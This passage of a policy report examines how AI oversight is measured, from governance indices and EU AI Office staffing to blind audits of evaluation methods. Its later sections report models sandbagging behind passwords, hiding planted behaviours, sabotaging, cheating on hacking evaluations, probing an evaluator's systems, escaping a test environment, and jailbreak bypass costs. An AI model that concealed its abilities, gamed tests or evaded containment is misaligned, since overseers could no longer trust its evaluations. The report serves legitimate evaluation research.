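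The mapping applies a similarly strict standard to incident reporting. According to Schwab and colleagues, a complete duty names who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to anyone who fails to send it. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Only three provisions in the collection stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third was a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. The World Internet Conference's questions don't cover deadlines or penalties, so a country could be in tier A with a duty to report "promptly" and no penalty for failing to report.

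Of 127 prohibitions, 56% specified no way to detect a breach. The share was higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. Such a ban can still work through the police or complaints, as other criminal laws do, but that is hard to imagine for a dangerous capability that only a specialist test would reveal.

### Averages and weights

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 documents on how they address 29 risks. The documents include the EU's AI Act, the international Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of several AI companies. For each risk, a document scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64 out of 3. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight areas, 58% of the scores were 0 and only 2% were 3. Nearly all the 3s went to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law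 on online platforms.

The low average is a poor measure of whether the risks are covered. Suppose that each of the 29 risks had one excellent law with strict enforcement, and that the other 20 documents did not address that risk. Every risk would be fully covered, yet the average would be 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14. The average falls whenever someone adds a specialised document to the list, even a very good one. A more useful measure for each risk and each country would be the best score among the documents that apply there.

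Eleven of the 29 risks scored near zero in all 21 documents, and this finding holds despite the objection. These risks include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, and an AI emergency that requires several countries to coordinate. However, Franklin chose the documents for their prominence, so a less prominent one might cover some of these risks.

Company policies scored well on technical safety. Anthropic's policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. But a company's policy applies only to that company, which can rewrite it, while the Act applies to every provider on the EU market. Franklin warns that the high scores create a "false sense of coverage", and points out that the same policies contain almost nothing about lost jobs or concentrated markets. No voluntary document scored 3 on any risk, partly because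 the scale reserves 3 for provisions backed by such things as penalties, licences, audits or oversight bodies.

An average can also hide a missing step. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a way to score a country's whole collection of AI policies from 1 to 5. They designed it with seven countries and the EU in mind but have not yet scored any complete collection. The framework has five categories, each worth 20% of the total: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social impact. Enforceability is one of six equally weighted criteria in the feasibility category, so it makes up about 3.3% of the total. Economic growth makes up 4%, because its category has only five criteria.

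A country that scored 5 on everything except enforceability, where it scored 1, would have a total of

0.033 × 1 + 0.967 × 5 ≈ 4.87

This looks close to perfect. But in the oversight chain, the chance of stopping a hazard is zero if restrictions never take effect. Legal force has even less weight. It is one of at least four parts of enforceability, so it makes up at most 0.8% of the total. Prabhakar and colleagues would give South Korea's AI Basic Act 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary framework 2. This three-point gap would change the total by at most 0.025.

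Other criteria in the framework, such as the authority of institutions and human control over systems, also bear on enforcement. Prabhakar and colleagues present equal weights as a transparent starting point and tell readers to look at the category results before the total. They also allow other weights if researchers declare them before scoring. For precaution, changing the weights only partly solves the problem, because any weighted average lets a high score in one area offset a low score in another, and an excellent training programme can't make up for the lack of a withdrawal power. The World Internet Conference's researchers avoid this problem by not calculating a total.

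### Would another coder give the same answer?

Coding documents requires judgement. Two people may disagree about whether a minister's speech counts as a response to an incident, or whether a guideline is specific enough to count as a provision. If they disagree often, a country's score depends partly on who coded its documents.

Researchers usually test this by having two people code the same documents separately and then measuring how often they agree. Simple agreement can mislead when most answers are the same. Suppose two coders each answer "no" to 80% of the questions and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

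κ = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Prabhakar and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between coders with a version of kappa for ordered scores, calculated before the coders discuss their differences. They have not yet run this test. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The other three projects rely on different checks. In its account of its method, the World Internet Conference says that researchers verified the evidence, but it gives no rate of agreement. Franklin seems to have done the scoring alone, and published the scores and supporting excerpts so that others could challenge them. Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher and had outside experts check the findings for all twenty. They also used a language model to find passages and propose codes for about 80% of their 587 records, and a researcher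 checked each one. These checks can catch mistakes, but someone who sees a proposed answer may accept it even if they would not have chosen it themselves. Measuring how often that happens would require a second person to code the same material without seeing the proposed answers.

Even a small error rate can matter when a tier depends on several answers. A country needs three "yes" answers to reach tier A for incident reporting. If coders recognise a true "yes" 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will place about one in seven countries that deserve tier A in a lower tier (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%).

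A single coding judgement can also change a main finding. According to the abstract of the twenty-jurisdiction mapping, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings list South Korea's AI law as a second example. Whether the EU is unique depends on how a coder reads one article of that law.

### What the documents leave out

Official documents can make oversight look weaker than it is. In their mapping, Schwab and colleagues found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but an expert told them that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI may lose its licence. After Chile's consumer agency recommended transparency about AI, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves, according to another expert.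 The researchers learned all this from people who knew the countries, and would have classed all three measures as weak from the texts alone.

Documents can also make oversight look stronger than it is, since a government can pass a detailed law without enforcing it. All four projects give at least some credit for what governments or companies have written down. Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling gives reason to distrust such evidence, and governments can game it once they care about their scores.

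The World Internet Conference's report warns that failing to find evidence does not prove that a country lacks an arrangement, but its scoring counts a question without evidence as a "no", and enough of these lower the tier. A government that publishes little, or whose website foreign researchers can't easily use, will therefore look less prepared than it is. Prabhakar and colleagues would mark such an item "not scorable", leave it out of the average, and report how much of the framework the researchers could score. This makes gaps in the evidence clearer, but a government could raise its average by hiding its weakest areas. Reporting a range would avoid both problems. The low end would count every unknown as a "no", and the high end would count it as a "yes".

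The coders' affiliations matter too, because the coding depends so much on judgement. The World Internet Conference's programme has leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, and its contributors include European and American specialists. However, its writing group comes entirely from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself, and China is among the countries it assessed. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other companies with an interest in AI rules also contributed. One institution in the writing group, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has its own safety benchmark, and countries get credit for having one. The published criteria allow researchers elsewhere to repeat the coding, and these affiliations are a reason to do so, although they don't show that the results are biased.

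The mapping of middle powers raises a similar question. One of its authors works at The Future Society, a think tank that helps lead a campaign for international bans on certain uses and capabilities of AI. The paper compares national prohibitions with that campaign's categories and finds that they fall short. The choice of what to count reflects a view about which prohibitions matter, though the counts may well be right.

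### Checking scores against results

None of the four projects tests whether countries or documents with better scores are associated with less harm from AI. Prabhakar and colleagues state this limit directly and leave a comparison with enforcement records and incident data to later studies. Schwab and colleagues coded what rules require, not what happens in practice. Franklin describes even the top score as a sign of intent rather than success.

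Comparing countries' scores with the harm they record would be difficult. A country with a good reporting system will record more incidents than one without, so better oversight could look like greater danger. Many countries also use the same few models, and a developer that fixes a fault because of one regulator usually fixes it for everyone. Countries with weak oversight then benefit too, which reduces the difference between them and the others. With only 24 countries, the correlation between scores and harm would have to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

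Researchers could start with a result closer to what the indices measure. When a fault appears in a product sold in many countries, they could record how long each country's authority took to learn of it and how long the product stayed available in that country. If countries in tier A for incident reporting and deployment control were no faster than those in tier C, the tiers would be measuring only what countries have on paper. The researchers would need cases in which national authorities acted separately, because a company that withdrew the product everywhere at once would spoil the comparison.

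## Staff, money and access: what regulators have to work with

Legal powers are of little use to an authority without staff, money and access to models. Staff figures, budgets and job advertisements give some evidence of these resources. They are more concrete than the tiers and averages in the policy indices, but figures with similar names often measure different things.

### Counting the AI Office

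On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, launched in 2024, gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, around 30 of them working on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. The total had passed 125 by autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In late July 2026 a Commission official put it at 145, as reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

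Only about half of these people enforce the Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units in the Office, including one for robotics, one for health and one for "AI for Societal Good". Two others, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, do most of the enforcement. They had 34 and 38 people in July 2026, or 72 in total.

Other published figures for the safety staff differ slightly. In the months before August 2026, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of parliament that the AI Safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Two days before the official spoke to Soares, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the "evaluation unit" 36 staff. None of the six units has that name, but the AI Safety unit evaluates models,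 so the 36 are probably the same people. In late September the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Arrivals, departures and different ways of counting temporary staff could explain a gap of four or five people. The 36-person headline is therefore roughly right for the people who test models, but it leaves out the lawyers and compliance staff who would build a case against a provider.

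The figures for future hiring are easier to misread. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 more people. In July 2026 the Commission proposed 38 more, which Soares describes as subject to the 2027 budget, but ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) treated them as part of an expansion already under way. The Commission's advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports Soares. It estimates about 40 openings during 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel. The 38 and the 40 are probably mostly the same posts, so adding them would count many twice. If all 40 people arrive and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 112 staff.

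### Pay and the speed of hiring

The Office may struggle to fill these posts in a year. It grew by about 20 people between autumn 2025 and July 2026, or two a month, and at that rate 40 more would take 20 months. It had planned to recruit 35 people by the end of 2025, which would have brought it to around 160. But it has grown faster before, adding about 40 people in the nine months after Voss's count.

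Pay is one obstacle. According to Transformer, the Office's advertised salaries in 2025 ran from $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Most Europeans would consider that a good salary, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales leave little room to offer more to people with rare skills.

The process also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants must be EU citizens, and a consultant on EU staffing told Transformer that there is probably also an unwritten wish to balance nationalities. The new posts start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Recruitment has become a substantial job. The European Commission's (2026) advertisement for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit lists help with recruiting enforcement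 staff as a possible key task.

Senior vacancies can last even longer. Applications to be the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, who supports its work on testing models, closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser. By then, the most capable models had changed several times. The AI Safety unit also had no permanent head in autumn 2025.

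### The British and American institutes

The UK AISI grew much faster. It had over 150 staff by Voss's count in December 2024 and around 250 by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Even a year later, the AI Office's safety unit was less than half the size of AISI's technical staff. AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures Transformer quotes from the think tank Center for Future Generations. These sums are not annual budgets, so they show a difference in initial ambition more than in what each body can spend in 2026.

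Transformer gives several reasons for AISI's speed. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay more than the usual civil service rates. Its founders set it up to avoid much of the normal government bureaucracy. It has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on advanced models, while the AI Office must also answer complaints, write guidelines and prepare cases that will survive in court. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

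The US CAISI's resources are harder to establish. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. That is small compared with AISI's initial funding, even if the $10 million covered only one year. The institute has since changed its name and mission, so the figure is a poor guide to its budget in late 2026.

### How many people would be enough?

Campaigners have proposed two targets for the AI Office. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based this number on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and on the UK, which already had over 150 people working on advanced AI without a law to enforce. These comparisons are reasonable as politics, but they aren't based on the work the AI Office has to do.

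The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites this target and Pour Demain's finding that the planned staff and budget look inadequate, but does not give the calculation behind the number. Eight think tanks later repeated the target in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The letter adds political weight to the figure but is not further evidence for it. Pour Demain's target covers different work from Voss's, which includes a compliance unit that deals with more than general-purpose models.

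Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August 2026. As a rough measure of workload, the Office's 38 safety staff amount to at most 1.3 people per provider, or 2.4 if the compliance unit is included. This average is a little misleading, because the Office had not yet had informal contact with most of these providers, and few of those are likely to have models as dangerous as the most capable ones. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. If half of the safety staff worked on five such developers, each developer would get almost four people, and the other 25 or more providers would share the remaining 19.

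Staff-weeks per major release are a better measure of testing capacity. Suppose each person works 44 weeks a year, spending half that time examining new models and the rest building tools, writing guidance and handling incidents.

| Safety staff | Major releases a year | Staff-weeks per release |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 20 | 42 |
| 38 | 40 | 21 |
| 58 | 20 | 64 |
| 58 | 40 | 32 |

The rows with 58 staff assume that the safety unit gets half of the 40 new posts.

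Whether 42 staff-weeks is enough depends on what an examination involves. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If three people spent four weeks on each of these four risks, one examination would take 48 staff-weeks. The present unit could then examine about 17 releases a year, and the larger one about 26.

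Developers don't space their releases evenly, however. An examination of this kind occupies 12 people for a month, and the present unit has the equivalent of 19 available at any time. If two developers released major models in the same week, the unit would have to delay one examination or do both less thoroughly. All of these figures are guesses, and better automated tests could cut the work considerably. The AI Office could replace the guesses with records of how long its examinations take, which would be a much stronger argument for more staff than an analogy with another team.

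### A comparison with aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a similar shortage at one of its offices. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying new designs, under its supervision. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, an international panel of aviation authorities examined how the FAA had approved the aircraft. The panel's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) reported that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did such work. It recommended reviewing whether the office had enough experienced engineers.

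The FAA therefore had more people for one manufacturer than the AI Office's safety unit has for over 30 providers, and the panel still doubted that it had enough. But the comparison is limited, because the FAA must review and approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and the AI Office has no similar duty. The FAA's staff can also draw on thousands of colleagues and decades of accident investigations. And the panel didn't show that a bigger office would have prevented the crashes, since Boeing hadn't given the FAA's engineers important information about the system that caused them.

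### National authorities

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most products that other companies build on them. A national authority would usually supervise the medicine assistant in the invented case. Each EU country had to designate at least two bodies by 2 August 2025. One is a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale. The other is a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can fine companies.

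Many countries missed the deadline. In the latest official count, from spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 countries. Three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, had not yet formally adopted the decision. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, also gives a total of eight for March 2026.

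An unofficial count suggests more progress. On 17 June 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, listed nine countries that had designated both kinds of authority, 12 that had partly done so and six that had designated neither. Germany, which was missing from the official list, now has a contact point, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August.

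The law firm CMS gives a different account in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which says that every country complied with its duty to notify the Commission. The two claims are compatible if CMS counted every body with some responsibility for products that contain AI, while the Commission listed only the one office in each country that outsiders should contact. A toy-safety inspectorate could be among the 2,000 even if none of its staff has ever tested an AI system.

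None of these counts includes staff or budgets, and a country that has designated an authority may have given it no new money. Evidence on skills is also thin. For *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), the UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending, surveyed government bodies about their own use of AI. Of the 87 that responded, 70% described skills as a barrier. The survey relied on the bodies' own judgement and didn't ask about regulating AI. But bodies that can't find people to run an AI system will probably also struggle to find people who can examine one.

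### Access to models

To test a model, even a large and skilled staff needs access to it, preferably before release and without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The developer's own test results matter too, because outsiders can't repeat months of internal work in a few weeks. Regulators also need truthful answers to their questions, and the power to compel them if the developer refuses.

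Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine providers that refuse. AISI, by contrast, depends on companies' consent, but it often tests models before release. CAISI's predecessor obtained similar early access through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The EU's formal powers are weakest before release. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, the AI Act generally exempts pre-release testing. This left the Commission's position unclear in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

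Negotiating for access can be slow, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic released it only to a limited number of organisations. On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access and was testing the model. The talks had taken five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had already been using the model for three months.

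By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI*, points out that officials could now examine Mythos 5 themselves instead of relying on its developer's assessment. This is a gain because European hospitals and power companies need to know what attackers with such a model could do. But the access came after deployment, so ENISA's findings would come too late to affect the original release, though they could still lead to better safeguards or help defenders prepare.

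The timing also does not show how much the new law helped. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand it. Anthropic may have given access because it expected a formal demand, or it may have finished arrangements it had already promised. ENISA's wait for the next model will be more informative, because the Commission will have the power from the start. If ENISA again waits three months, the power will have made little difference to the speed of access.

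### Why a small body can do better than a large one

Headcount is an input measure. More staff can raise the chance that someone tests a system and notices a hazard, but only if they have the right skills, tools and access. Extra staff may not improve the later steps of the oversight chain. AISI has more testers than the AI Office but can't order a company to withdraw a model, so ranking the two by staff numbers would put them in the wrong order for the last step.

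A small body of experts may also find more hazards than a large one of generalists. Suppose that revealing a hidden capability takes a technique that only one in 20 general testers would think of. If testers work independently, a team of 30 generalists has a 79% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95³⁰), while five specialists who each have a 50% chance would find it 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The small team would also cost less, even at much higher salaries. Once specialists have built a good test, they can run it on every later model with little extra work.

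A small regulator can also draw on outside experts. The AI Office and national authorities can consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, although the panel did not meet until mid-2026.

This reasoning works for finding a rare flaw in one important model, but less well for handling complaints from 27 countries, checking documents from 30 providers or running several investigations at once, where the amount of work staff can do matters more than their brilliance. Small teams are also more vulnerable to departures. If two of the five specialists left for better-paid jobs, the chance of finding the hidden capability would fall from 97% to 88%. If the team of 30 lost two people, its chance would fall only from 79% to 76%.

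## Controlled tests of pre-deployment evaluation and red-teaming

Researchers measure how often testers miss a hazard by planting a flaw in a model and asking testers to find it without telling them what it is. The share of planted flaws that testers find is an estimate of P(detected | tested), the second factor in the oversight chain. Results from these experiments in 2025 and 2026 ranged from perfect to worse than guessing.

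### From a threat to a release decision

A pre-deployment evaluation has six steps, and errors can occur at each. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical evaluation of whether a model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network.

| Step | In this evaluation | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who could cause harm, and how | An amateur asks the model for help | The real danger is different, such as the model breaking in without being asked |
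| Task set | 50 practice networks | The practice networks are easier or harder to enter than a real hospital's |
| Elicitation: drawing out the model's full ability | Testers give the model tools and several hours per network | An attacker with more computing power gets more out of the model, or the model hides its ability |
| Scoring | A program counts the break-ins | The program counts cheating as success |
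| Threshold | 20 break-ins out of 50 count as dangerous | The score lands on the wrong side by chance |
| Release decision | The developer adds safeguards first | The developer ignores the result |

How testers elicit a model's capabilities has a large effect on evaluation results. In 2026 AISI showed that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast AI appears to be advancing. A finding that a model can't break into a network therefore holds only for the computing power the testers allowed, and a criminal group or a foreign government may have more.

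Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that cheats receives credit for a skill it may lack. To catch this, AISI built a monitor and checked it against examples staff had identified by hand. AISI treats the monitor's count as a lower bound because the monitor probably misses some cheating. In one evaluation, which a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. That run did not measure the intended skill, but it was good evidence of how far the model would go to get a high score.

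Chance matters most near the threshold. Suppose the model in the table would enter 45% of all networks of this kind. That is over the 40% threshold, but the model has about a one-in-five chance of entering fewer than 20 of any particular 50 and wrongly passing. With 200 networks and the same threshold, that chance falls to about 7%. Larger task sets cost more, however. Many of the legal provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined also set no threshold.

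### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding blind test so far of whether auditors can detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. Two teams of three or four people competed. The red team prepared five models, training two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally. The red team could also give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

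In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from random guessing. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Its most useful technique was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

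That problem may matter less to a precautionary authority than it did in the game. To judge whether a model can help build a weapon, the authority needs the model's true score more than it needs to know whether the first score was deceptive. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging before they rely on a result. An outside evaluator could do the same, but only with permission to train the model, which is much deeper access than permission to query it. The technique may also work less well on models that sandbag strategically, since passwords are a simple stand-in for that behaviour.

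Anthropic's auditors did much better with an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

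Neither experiment is large enough to estimate an error rate. An audit method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so Anthropic's perfect score doesn't rule out a sensitivity that low at the usual 95% level. A method that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would clear both harmless models about 5% of the time. The sandbagging game had only one blue team, and a better team might have won. The two experiments do suggest that concealment makes an audit much harder. Anthropic's test supports a claim about models that make no effort to hide, which are not the models auditors worry about most.

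*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical method for detecting underperformance that needs only a model's answers. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is. It can therefore reveal improbable patterns, such as a candidate failing easy questions but passing hard ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on targeted questions and 29 of 30 in which a trigger set off the underperformance. It caught only 11 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed uniformly.

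Uniform underperformance is hard to detect because it looks like a real lack of ability. Similarly, the hardest sandbaggers to detect in the sandbagging game were those the red team had trained to imitate a real, weaker model. If two of 100 models underperformed uniformly, the statistical alarm would on average catch 0.7 of them and flag almost ten honest ones. The alarm is still a sensible first check because it takes few resources. The method worked about as well with 100 questions as with 196.

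### What better tools and more access add

Human audits are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead. The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

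With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the suspect model. Tools for examining a model's internal activity were less effective, although they helped with some models. One of them, which altered the internal activity to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

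The agent often failed to benefit from tools that had produced the right evidence. Sometimes it hardly used them, and sometimes it couldn't tell useful results from noise or didn't draw the right conclusion. A legal right to inspect a model's internals may therefore be of little use to an authority that lacks people or programs that can interpret them.

The best tool also depends on the flaw. When the agent studied conversations generated by Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a hidden concern with animal welfare, detections fell from 60 of 64 to 37. An authority that picked tools by their average score would drop Petri and miss more of the deferential models.

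The way the researchers planted a flaw affected the agent's success even more than its tools did. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. With its best tool, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on the first half, with an implied rate of about 31% on the second. Real flaws usually arise by accident, and nobody knows which half they resemble more. A single sensitivity figure for "hidden behaviour" would therefore mislead, so an authority should report results separately for each training method.

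These percentages also depend on the auditor. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and had a limited amount of text in which to investigate. A stronger agent might find much more. But ten guesses is a generous allowance, and all 56 models had a flaw, so the experiment can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a sound model. The blue team in the sandbagging game might have looked quite good if nobody had counted its false alarms.

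More time probably also helps, but these experiments don't isolate its effect. The blue team in the sandbagging game improved from one correct answer to two, but it had 80 more hours, new methods and what it had already learned about the same five models. An experiment that varied only the hours would be fairly easy to run with automated auditors, and would help determine how many staff-weeks an AI Office evaluation needs.

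### Do separate evaluators agree?

If two competent institutes test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, at least one is wrong. Government institutes have investigated such differences through joint exercises of their international network, whose members include AISI, the AI Office and bodies in Singapore, Japan, Canada and Kenya.

After a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes concluded that small differences in method can greatly affect results. Its second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined whether results change with the language of the test and how AI evaluators compare with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

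The International Network's third joint testing exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In the results AISI published, the highest rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were about 99%. The exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

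Evaluators increasingly use a language model as a judge because an agent can produce more text than people have time to read. In the same exercise, these judges frequently disagreed with human annotators, and the participants concluded that the models couldn't yet reliably replace people. The models of late 2026 are much more capable and may be better judges, but an authority that relies on one should still have people score a sample of the same runs and should publish the rate of agreement.

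In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Because the two institutes worked together, their shared verdict can't show whether they would have agreed if they had worked separately. In a better test, several institutes would assess the same models against the same threshold without consulting each other, and their verdicts would then be compared. Some models should have planted flaws, since institutes that use the same software and tasks might all make the same mistake.

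### Expert hours as a measure of safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while much red-teaming measures how well its safeguards stop people from misusing that capability. If expert red-teamers eventually get past every safeguard, evaluators can tell strong safeguards from weak ones by how long each took to break, but not from a list of successes.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. AISI found weaknesses in every system, but bypassing one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as bypassing those of a model released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety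 rules.

This is good evidence that developers can strengthen safeguards when they try, but it does not mean that their models resist every kind of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model whose safeguards took the red team about five hours to bypass for a narrow category of biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had invested in protecting against a subset of requests. A single bypass time for the whole model would hide this roughly 30-fold difference.

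Expert hours have other limits. They depend on the team's skill and on how much it remembers from earlier models. They measure only the first attacker's effort, because once someone publishes a bypass, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes it. Automation may also make the measure obsolete. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that takes a human expert a day to break may delay a program much less.

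Money is a better unit when attackers use programs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. The testers found none for the two strongest models, so the higher figure estimates the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend on them. FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety" and describes its figures as optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker.

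Some arithmetic shows why finding no bypass is weak evidence. Suppose experts find bypasses at a constant average rate, and a red team works for 60 hours without success. At the 95% level, the team can rule out only average times shorter than about 20 hours:

P(no bypass in 60 hours) = e^(−60/20) ≈ 0.05

A safeguard that takes 20 hours to break, on average, could therefore have passed the test by luck. Even a much better safeguard could fail soon after release. If experts needed 600 hours on average to break it, a 60-hour test would find nothing 90% of the time. But if people outside the company then spent a total of 2,000 equally skilled hours on the model, at least one of them would succeed about 96% of the time. A popular model could attract that much work within days.

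The calculation is too pessimistic if outsiders are less skilled than the red team, and too optimistic if they have ideas the red team missed. A finding of "no bypass found" is of little use to an authority unless the red team also reports its hours, its access and the kinds of misuse it attempted.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Every test relies on the assumption that a model will behave roughly the same way after release. That assumption is becoming harder to defend, although differences in behavior don't always make models look safer in testing than they are.

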